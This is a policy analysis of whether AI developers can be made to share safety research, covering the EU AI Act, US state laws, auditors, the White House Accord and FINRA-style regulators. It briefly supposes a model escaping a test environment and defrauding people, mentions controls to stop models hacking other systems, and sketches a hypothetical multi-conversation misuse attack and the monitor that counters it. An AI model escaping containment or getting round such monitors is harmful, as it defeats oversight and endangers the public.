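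Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents with possible corrective measures, and keep the model secure. Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a Model Report that documents the risks it found and what it did about them. The AI Office must keep this confidential. The public gets only summaries, and only when publication is needed to reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore sees much more than American regulators do, although the European public may see less than the public in California.

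In a recital to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Code, signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages. Recitals explain a text's purpose and help readers interpret it, but they impose no duties, and none of the chapter's measures obliges a signatory to give its mitigation methods to another provider. The European Code therefore gives sharing about the same force as the Hiroshima Code does.

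The provision on outside researchers is more promising. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. A signatory's disclosure policy must allow publication within 30 business days, unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay. Competitors can read the resulting papers, so this provision supports shared research more strongly than any other in the four regimes. However, outsiders can more easily discover a model's faults than learn how its developer fixed them.

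The EU rules cover many of the same subjects as the Hiroshima process. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization, compared them with version 2.0 of the HAIP reporting framework. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the framework's questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly with EU law or the Code.

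Ségerie and Salter conclude that companies can reuse evidence prepared for the EU when they fill in the HAIP questionnaire. Describing their practices already took little effort, and reuse reduces it further. The figures don't show that the questionnaire and EU law overlap on research sharing, because a question and a legal duty can both cover risk assessment without either involving other developers. Reuse can still benefit outsiders, because HAIP reports are public and a company that volunteers one can include material that EU law required it to show only to officials.

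### Copying guidance into a statute

The simplest way to make guidance binding is to rewrite it as a legal duty. Companies adopt a voluntary practice, legislators notice that some do it badly or not at all, and a statute then requires it of every company above a threshold. California's legislators described this process in SB 53. They found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks a best practice, but that "not all developers" reported enough, so the state needed standardized rules. New York's legislators gave almost the same reason.

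Neither statute names the Hiroshima Code. Their drafters seem to have started from what companies were already doing, much of which had also been promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. That would help explain why the statutes require companies to publish a framework but not to share research, since the industry had no well-defined practice of exchanging research that the drafters could copy.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, supports this reading. It compares nine texts, including six state bills, the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter and the Seoul commitments. Four measures recurred: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If this pattern holds, a duty to share research is unlikely to become law until several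 large developers already share it in some regular and recognizable way.

When states copy one another's laws, they also copy the omissions. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sets out the company's view that states should pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard. The elements he considers essential are safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and he warns against "policy creep" beyond these. A company that operates in every state has good reason to want uniform rules, but a state that added a duty to share research would depart from the template.

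The same template has reached Congress. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, not yet formally introduced. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that parts of its disclosure section, Section 111, come almost word for word from SB 53. The draft's important addition is to let the Commerce Department set rules for the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks and model reports. Bullock argues that California has no realistic way to demand better documents, and cites xAI, which he thinks complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms.

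Better descriptions of risk-mitigation research would not amount to sharing it. The draft's provisions on sharing serve other purposes. One would renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and another would promote research cooperation with allied governments. For three years, the draft would also block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expects courts to read this phrase broadly enough to cover more than the existing frontier safety laws. If he is right, a state probably couldn't add a duty to share this research during that time.

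### Requiring developers to address standards and best practice

Legislators can also refer to guidance without copying it. The first of the ten topics in a Californian safety framework is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York and Illinois laws include the same item. The advantage is that the content can change without a new law, because developers automatically have to address a standard adopted next year.

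If an international standards body adopted a standard under which developers tell each other about failed safeguards, a large developer in California would have to take account of it when describing its approach to standards. The developer could write that it reviews new international standards every year and adopts those it considers suitable. That would probably satisfy the statute, even if the developer had read the sharing standard and decided not to adopt it.

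If a large developer wrote in its framework that it follows the sharing standard, it would have to do so, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. This is currently the clearest way for research sharing to become binding in California, but developers can choose whether to make the commitment, and can later withdraw it by publishing the change and a justification.

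The Hiroshima Code itself may well fall outside the phrase, and a developer could reasonably leave it out. Governments wrote it, so it is not an industry consensus, and it is too general to be a standard in the usual technical sense.

SB 53 contains a stronger kind of reference for incident reports. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. Meeting the document's standards satisfies the state's reporting duty, and failing to meet them violates state law. Guidance with no legal force of its own thus becomes enforceable against a developer that opts in. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. All three provisions cover only federal texts, so the G7's guidance does not qualify.

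Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, a developer could gain protection from liability for some severe harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. This option would adopt the EU's rules as they stand, and those rules don't address sharing methods with rivals.

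### A code that signatories can use to show compliance

The EU gives legal weight to a code that companies may refuse to sign. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office then brings together developers and independent experts to work out what these duties involve, and the Commission assesses whether the resulting code is adequate. Signing doesn't change a company's duties, but it lets the company point to the code's measures as evidence that it complies. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

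Following the Code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard would. European standards bodies draw up these technical standards at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that meets one has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A code of practice carries no such presumption, and providers may "rely on" one only until a harmonised standard is published.

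The difference matters when the AI Office suspects that a provider missed a serious risk despite running every test its document called for. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, the office has to overcome the presumption of conformity, whereas adherence to the Code is only evidence for the office to weigh. The office would probably be reluctant to penalize a company for following a code that the Commission had judged adequate, but the company's legal position is weaker than it would be under a standard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the Code's copyright chapter similarly does not guarantee compliance with copyright law.

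This route could in principle make research sharing close to compulsory, because most large providers would rather sign a code than design their own proof of compliance. But the underlying duty, in Article 55, concerns the risks of a provider's own model. A company that refused to share a method with its rivals could decline to sign and plausibly argue that its own model was safe anyway. A standards body that tried to add a sharing requirement would face the same objection.

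### Laws against deception

A company can be liable for a false statement even if it made the statement voluntarily. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial practices. It has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions.

Under a more specific ban in SB 53, which New York and Illinois adopted, a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It is not limited to the documents that the law requires, so it probably covers answers in the voluntary HAIP questionnaire. A large developer that falsely claimed in its HAIP report to have a testing programme could then face a fine in California, although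 neither the G7 nor the OECD can punish it.

For research sharing, the effect depends on how precise the company's statement is. If a company wrote that it tells the other members of an industry forum about every newly discovered method of defeating its safeguards, a regulator could check this against the record. A statement that it "shares research where appropriate" would leave the regulator almost nothing to disprove.

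### One finding under the four regimes

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model that exceeds every compute threshold. The developer's testers find that users who spread a request over several conversations can get usable instructions for a mass poisoning in 6% of attempts. Its engineers then build a monitor that compares a user's conversations, which cuts the rate to 0.3%. Other developers would want to know the pattern of the attack, how the monitor works, and which earlier designs failed.

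| Regime | What it must publish | What it must report in confidence | What it may keep from other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Summary of the risk assessment, its results and other steps under the framework | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Attack pattern, monitor design, failed designs |
| Illinois | The same, in machine-readable form | The same, plus access for auditors from 2028 | The same |
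| EU, under the Code | Summary, if needed to reduce systemic risk | Model Report covering the risk and the mitigation | The same |
| Hiroshima Code alone | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

In California, the developer could probably comply by writing that its tests had revealed a risk of misuse across conversations and that new safeguards had brought the risk below its threshold. If it gave a fuller account, it could redact what was necessary to protect its trade secrets or public safety, but it would have to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A rival could learn from the summary that the problem exists and that the developer has solved it, which is somewhat useful, but it would have to find the solution itself.

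The AI Office in Brussels would learn much more. If its staff later read a second company's Model Report and saw that its model had the same weakness but no comparable monitor, they could press that company to reduce the risk. But their duty of confidentiality would make it hard to share the first company's monitor design.

Now suppose the attack succeeds after release and poisons 60 people. The developer must report the incident to each state within the deadline. The report must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but it need not explain how to prevent a recurrence. In the EU, Article 55 also requires the developer to report possible corrective measures to the authorities, and the monitor might well be one of them. If the monitor had caught the attacker in time, the developer would generally have had no incident to report to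 the states.

If the engineers had instead found a way to stop the model from giving worse career advice to women, the state laws would not apply. EU rules might cover the problem if it were severe and widespread enough to threaten fundamental rights across the Union. The research-sharing clause clearly covers it, because the G7 listed harmful bias as a research priority in Action 8.

### Japan and South Korea

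Most governments have not gone as far as these four. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many of these governments have set up bodies to study advanced models, but almost none of those bodies can act on their findings.

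Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, has also kept its domestic rules soft. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms and says companies should cooperate with public policy, but it sets no fines. A Japanese developer that doesn't share its safety research is in much the same position as it was under the G7's text.

South Korea takes a firmer approach. Since January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required companies to identify, assess and reduce risks in systems above a compute threshold, and to send the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues count this kind of risk assessment separately from evaluation. The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. As in the American states, the information goes to officials, and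 the Act gives other developers no right to see it.

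## Certification and labelling: what outside bodies would check

A developer that publishes a safety framework under California's law describes how it manages risk, but the state has few people who could judge whether the description is true or the methods are effective. Certification gives that work to an outside body. Someone writes a standard, and a government or accreditation body approves organizations to test developers against it. An approved organization then examines the developer and grants or refuses a certificate.

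Whoever writes the standard decides which parts of a text such as the Hiroshima Code the tester will check. How much a developer will spend to pass depends on the reward for holding the certificate or the penalty for lacking it. If a valuable certificate required research sharing, sharing could become close to compulsory without any legislature ordering it. None of the main American proposals ties a certificate to research sharing in this way.

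### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' risk management. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete over how to reach them.

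Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft whose disclosure rules closely followed California's, described this idea in some detail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced models, would have licensed the verifiers. It would also have written rules on the minimum contents of an assessment, conflicts of interest, verifiers' funding and the loss of a licence. To support this work, the draft would have made CAISI a separate agency with $100 million a year in funding.

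The draft was weaker on consequences. According to Bullock, CAISI could have penalized a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records from one, but it was unclear what would happen if the verifier reported that the safeguards were poor. A developer that hired a verifier and shared its records might have been free to ignore the verifier's advice. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix this in a later draft.

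Obernolte and Trahan then cut the nearly 300-page draft down to a bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act. King, who supports the bill, describes three tiers of developer in the version they introduced.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | A licensed verifier judges every six months whether the safeguards are adequate |
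| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years | An auditor certifies that the developer follows its own framework |
| Other frontier developers | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but they must report on new models and serious incidents |

The checks in the top two tiers differ in kind. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release. An auditor of a large developer only looks for the test records, while a verifier of a very large developer must judge whether the test was hard enough to be meaningful. King compares this to the difference between checking that a student has answered the essay question and judging whether the argument is sound.

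For the top tier, the Commerce Department would set the technical qualifications verifiers need and how independent of their clients they must be. The developer would choose a licensed verifier and give it access to the company's operations and records. The verifier would then assess the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards. It would send the result to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, which would leave the company less room to negotiate over a draft. A verifier that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence.

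The consequences of a bad assessment are still vague. King writes that the department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or deployment. Without such a risk, an "inadequate" finding would warn the government and probably embarrass the company, but King describes no automatic penalty.

Research sharing is not a criterion in either check. The verifier decides whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk from its own models to an acceptable level, so a company can pass without sharing its safeguards with other developers. The auditor of a large developer checks whatever the company's framework contains, so sharing would count only if the company had chosen to promise it.

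A verifier that assessed several developers could still spread some knowledge indirectly, much as the AI Office could in Europe. If it had seen a safeguard at one developer, it could mark down another for lacking it, though the second developer's engineers would have to work out the design themselves.

King also points out two gaps in the thresholds. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but earned nothing would escape the top tier, because a developer must meet both financial thresholds to fall into it. And the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a company that built an equally capable model with less computation might escape the law altogether.

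Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws. The original would have overridden new state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. The change leaves states more room to add research sharing to their audits. As of 4 December 2026, neither version was law, and no American developer needed a federally licensed verifier.

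### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The statute gives the auditor little guidance. It calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and for auditors with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". People who audit frontier AI developers have barely started to agree on what such phrases mean in their field, whereas accountants have had generations to do so for company books.

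The law leaves details to be settled later, but doesn't explicitly give an Illinois agency the power to settle them. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed for a state law, but doubts that any state has the capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

Research sharing is not a criterion here either. The reference to best practices concerns how auditors do their work, so it would not oblige the developer to adopt every good practice in the industry.

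Bullock worries most that the developer pays its own auditor. If a strict auditor and a lenient one can both satisfy the law, the developer has a reason to hire the lenient one, and auditors who want to stay in business will learn this quickly. He expects that, over time, little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve them without scrutiny.

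King is more optimistic about competition under the FRONTIER Act. He argues that verifiers will build track records, and that no developer wants to work with one known to be slow or incompetent. That may be true, but a developer can value speed and competence without wanting a strict assessment. His stronger point is that a verifier could lose its licence. This depends on officials willing to scrutinise verifiers, and Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. A government could instead assign auditors to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies, though officials would have more work.

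### Ball's offer of protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 proposal would make certification voluntary. A legislature would set up a commission to license private standard-setting bodies that are technically credible and independent of industry. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its published safety and security standards, and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

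Ball reasons by analogy with older technologies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI models will be just as fundamental to the rest of the economy. He would leave developers liable for harm they cause more directly, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people online.

The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

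Ball lists safeguards that a system of this kind should encourage, including research on keeping models under control, monitoring for illicit use, public information about a developer's risk management, and government testing before release. The list does not include sharing findings with other developers.

A private body could still make sharing a condition of certification. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $40 million a year to a developer and ordinary certification costs $5 million. If the body also required the developer to share eight findings a year, at $3 million each as in the earlier example, the total cost would be $29 million and certification would still be worthwhile. But if another licensed body offered the same protection without requiring sharing, the developer could save $24 million by switching.

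Ball wants several bodies to compete, partly to hold down the cost of compliance. Such competition would tend to eliminate a sharing requirement, because most of the requirement's benefits go to companies that don't pay for it. The requirement would probably last only if the commission imposed it on every body it licensed.

Critics could also object that the protection comes too early. Nobody yet knows which standards prevent serious harm, so a legislature would be giving up ordinary negligence claims for an untested certificate. Ball replies that the alternative is worse, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first rules for frontier AI one case at a time. He adds that victims receive only about half of the compensation awarded in such litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers' fees and other costs.

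These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits alone are enough, but weaker reasons to remove them at the start. Ball's plan makes exceptions for the worst conduct, but a merely careless developer would keep its protection unless the private body caught the problem. The plan would also remove much of the threat that Bullock sees as the last restraint on rubber-stamp audits. A legislature could begin by capping damages and extend the protection only after certified developers had built a better safety record than uncertified ones.

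Another objection to any scheme in which private experts write or interpret the standard is that many of the people who understand frontier models work for the leading developers or used to. King expects former engineers from those companies to help staff the new verifiers. They know which tests are useful, but they may write standards that established companies already meet and newer ones find expensive. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by giving smaller developers lighter duties. Ball would let start-ups and developers of open models have their own certifying bodies.

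Neither remedy does much for research sharing, which drafters who start from industry practice will probably leave out, as state legislators did.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), agreeing to outside audits that no statute required. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

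According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's four points cover internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, outside assessments, and an independent committee of the board to review progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen among developers and, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026), said the agreement was "almost like a constitution in a way". However, courts normally enforce a constitution. A company that broke the agreement would break no law, but it would risk its reputation and its standing with the administration, which may matter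 a good deal to a firm that needs export licences or federal contracts.

The September text gave no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's deadlines, with xAI now named as SpaceX.

| By | Each company is to have |
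|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own team watching over model safety, an auditor from outside, and a public plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls and, as an aim only, a compliance review by an independent committee of its board |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. By New Year's Day, reporters can ask each company for its auditor's name. But companies have to hire auditors a month before the control standards are due, and those standards are internal, so each company may in effect set the criteria for its own audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

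Laws against deception could give the accord some force. If a signatory falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the statement as deceptive, and California could consider whether the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that openly missed a deadline would be harder to pursue because it would not have lied. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he is well placed to know what the companies promised, although Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

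Commentators disagree mainly about what should follow the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, with other questions still open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding regulation, while Duball writes that Trump still opposed federal legislation. These reports could both be true if the administration meant to act without Congress.

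None of the four points or the December deadlines requires companies to share research with each other. In an earlier set of White House commitments, made in 2023, seven companies promised to exchange information on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. That promise was vague and did not clearly cover methods for reducing the risks. When the White House moved to commitments with auditors and dates, it chose internal controls and left sharing out. The dispute over antitrust exemptions that September may have made a sharing clause awkward, but that is a guess.

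### What a label tells a buyer

The Hiroshima process has its own label. The OECD lists organizations that take part in the HAIP reporting framework under the Hiroshima brand, but says that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The brand shows buyers only that a company has answered a questionnaire about its practices. Nobody has tested the answers, and companies do not have to share research to be listed. Researchers in Tokyo have proposed scoring the reports, which would at least separate full answers from thin ones.

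Membership of the Frontier Model Forum also works somewhat like a label. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists three membership criteria. Companies must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's efforts, including its joint initiatives. The third criterion is closer to research sharing than anything in the American certification schemes, but a company could meet it by sending staff to meetings or helping to pay for a project, without sharing any unpublished findings.

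Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 for smart home devices such as cameras and routers. The label has four levels. The lowest requires manufacturers to avoid universal default passwords, provide software updates and give people a way to report vulnerabilities. The second adds requirements for secure design. At the third, an approved laboratory examines the software, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device. The label was voluntary at first, but Wi-Fi routers must now meet at least the lowest level to be sold in Singapore.

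The scheme doesn't require manufacturers to share security research with competitors. They must accept vulnerability reports from outside the company, but they can meet this duty by fixing their own products. An AI label modelled on this scheme could test how well a system resists misuse, but rivals would still have to find their own defences.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people in Britain chose between hypothetical smart devices. Participants were more likely to pick a device with a security label, and were willing to pay extra for it. They were not spending real money, so the effect in shops may well be smaller.

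The result also probably applies poorly to research sharing. People who buy a camera with a security label expect a safer camera, but a developer that shares its research still sells its customers the same model, and much of the benefit goes to customers of other companies. A few buyers may reward sharing out of principle, as some people do with fair-trade coffee. A government that buys AI for many departments has a more direct reason to reward it, because the government depends on several developers and gains when they all fix the same fault.

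### How an assessor could test for sharing

If a standard did include research sharing, an outside assessor could see findings the company had not released, which the public and most regulators cannot. If this access raised the chance of a penalty for withholding a finding from 1% to 20%, the fine needed in the earlier example would fall from $250 million to $12.5 million. Losing a certificate worth $12.5 million would have the same effect as the fine.

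She could measure sharing in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | Evidence the assessor needs | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | Published papers, tools and data | Split one result into several papers |
| Reuse by others | Confirmation from other developers that they used the work | Release convenient tools and keep back more important ones |
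| Time from finding to release | Dated internal research records | Record findings late |

Suppose Developer A records 20 findings on reducing risk in a year. It has good reason to keep five of them secret, and it publishes six of the other 15, usually about 14 months after discovery. Developer B records six findings and publishes them all within three months. Both companies would score six on a count of published findings. An assessor who can see the internal records would find that A published 40% of what it could have, while B published everything and did so much sooner.

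Reuse is the measure closest to the purpose of the research-sharing clause, since a finding helps other developers only if they can use it. But a verifier that reports every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require, would often have to give its opinion before anyone had tried the method. It could check for prompt release in the first assessment and for reuse in later ones. It would also have to allow for the possibility that other developers ignore a sound method because it doesn't suit the way they build their models.

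A developer that knew about these tests might keep awkward findings out of its research records. An assessor could get round this by starting from the product, because a filter that runs on every conversation is harder to hide than an experimental result. She could choose ten safeguards in a current model, ask which experiments led to each, and check whether the company had released the findings.

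If a finding is too dangerous to publish, the standard could accept sharing it with a closed group of developers instead. The assessor could then ask those developers whether they received enough detail to reproduce the result.

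## Charters and licences: sharing as a condition of operating

A charter can stop a developer from selling its model, whereas a developer that fails a certification can usually still sell, though perhaps to fewer buyers or with less protection in court. The charter may be a licence to release a frontier model, which the government can withdraw. It may instead give a private body power over an industry. If companies must belong to that body to do business, expulsion shuts them out of the market just as losing a licence would.

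Either kind of charter could make research sharing a condition of operating. A licensing agency could require a usable description of each new safeguard before a release, then pass it to other licence holders without the details that would help attackers. A self-regulatory organization could adopt the same rule for its members and run the exchange itself, with engineers who can judge whether a description is usable.

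A sharing condition would solve the problem in the earlier four-firm example, because no firm could withhold its research while the others shared theirs. A leading firm with little to learn from its rivals would still lose money, so it would probably lobby against the condition.

### Losing the market

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.5 million a day. New York's highest fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, would cost it roughly 13 hours of revenue, while a 30-day suspension would cost it about $164 million. A licence also shifts the burden of proof to the company. Officials enforcing a disclosure law have to discover that a company withheld something, whereas a company that needs a licence has to show before release that it met the conditions, and it earns nothing from the model during any dispute.

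The United States used this kind of power in June 2026 without a licensing law. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model before release at the government's request. Both companies called the moves excessive but complied. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, so other developers had no published conditions to learn from.

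The severity of exclusion also limits its use. No government is likely to withdraw a popular model because its developer held back one paper. A sharing rule would need smaller penalties, such as delaying a developer's next release until it shares its overdue findings. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests similarly graduated penalties for safety rules in general. A private regulator would impose extra tests or closer monitoring, and a federal agency would reserve suspensions and large fines for major violations.

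### Four plans for a FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join to trade securities. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them permanently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

Four proposals in 2026 would have copied some of this for AI. The legal site Lawfare published the first, Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), in April. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that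 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

| | Lawfare proposal, April | FARO, June | Hassabis's standards body, July | Treasury plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above thresholds that could include computing power, revenue and research spending | Companies that have developed a frontier model, at first one trained with 10²⁶ operations | Any organization whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Not reported |
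| Rule-making | Board of member firms and independent directors | Board of industry and independent directors | Body designs the tests, at first in consultation with developers | AI companies and Wall Street help set standards |
| Supervision | New federal agency | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | SEC |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension of a model, ban on operating | Binding rules, penalties unspecified | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails | Undecided |
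| Duty to share research with rivals | None listed | None | None | None reported |

The Lawfare proposal has the clearest sanctions. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test for biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results, and the regulator could block the release if they were poor. Other rules might require a minimum testing period, a minimum share of revenue for safety, outside audits and the publication of safety protocols. All of these concern a developer's own conduct, and the published protocols would describe the developer's practices. Thomas does not list a sharing rule, though one would fit easily, since Thomas wants rivals to be able to coordinate on safety without antitrust liability.

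Google's plan provides more for confidentiality than for sharing. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, companies could correct problems before a report became final, and the final report would go to the FARO in confidence. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a post introducing the paper, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary", although the paper allows for compulsory ones later. The FARO would keep a repository of benchmarks and standards. Developers could therefore end up using the same tests, a useful part of risk-mitigation research, while keeping their fixes to themselves.

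Hassabis proposes that developers be "encouraged" to publish technical details of their models and to fund safety research, among other good practices. The G7 used the same verb in its research-sharing clause, but Hassabis applies it to funding research and does not mention sharing the results. Developers would also share their models with the standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. This step would be voluntary at first but, unlike the encouraged practices, would become a condition of selling in the United States once the tests had proved reliable.

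He also gives a reason to keep some research from developers. He wants the body to build tests they cannot see, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

Thomas's July article contains the most promising route to a sharing duty, though he designed it for rules in general. He worries that an industry body would write one set of rules and then stop. He would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and impose its own if the response is inadequate. An agency that wanted to make the research-sharing clause binding could give the body six months, for example, to write a rule on exchanging safeguards, but only if the statute put that subject within the body's remit, because Thomas would limit the agency's edits to listed subjects.

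All of these plans focus on catastrophic or national security risks, so a sharing duty built on any of them would probably leave out research on bias, which the G7 included in Action 8. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* criticizes Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

### What became of the plans

Before the autumn, the administration had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for leading developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on it stalled. In late September the White House instead reached its accord with six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalized industry self-regulation whose vague reference to future "laws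 or regulations" leaves room for something tougher.

The question then passed to the administration's AI task force, which has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and is supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter in October, but a government committee's charter does not license developers or give a private body power over them. Stan notes that the task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to run the SEC, so he knows the FINRA model well.

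Hassabis had hoped for a working body "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By early December the companies had dates for hiring auditors, but neither Congress nor the president had created the body.

### What developers already exchange

The April proposal would turn the Frontier Model Forum into the regulator. Thomas considers the Forum close to being one already, lacking only legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

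These categories mainly cover what can go wrong. Learning of a new attack is valuable because a member can check its own model for the same weakness, but the member may still have to work out the defence. In the best-documented exchange, developers chose to share information about distillation, which people use to copy their products. That exchange protects the companies' commercial interests at least as much as the public.

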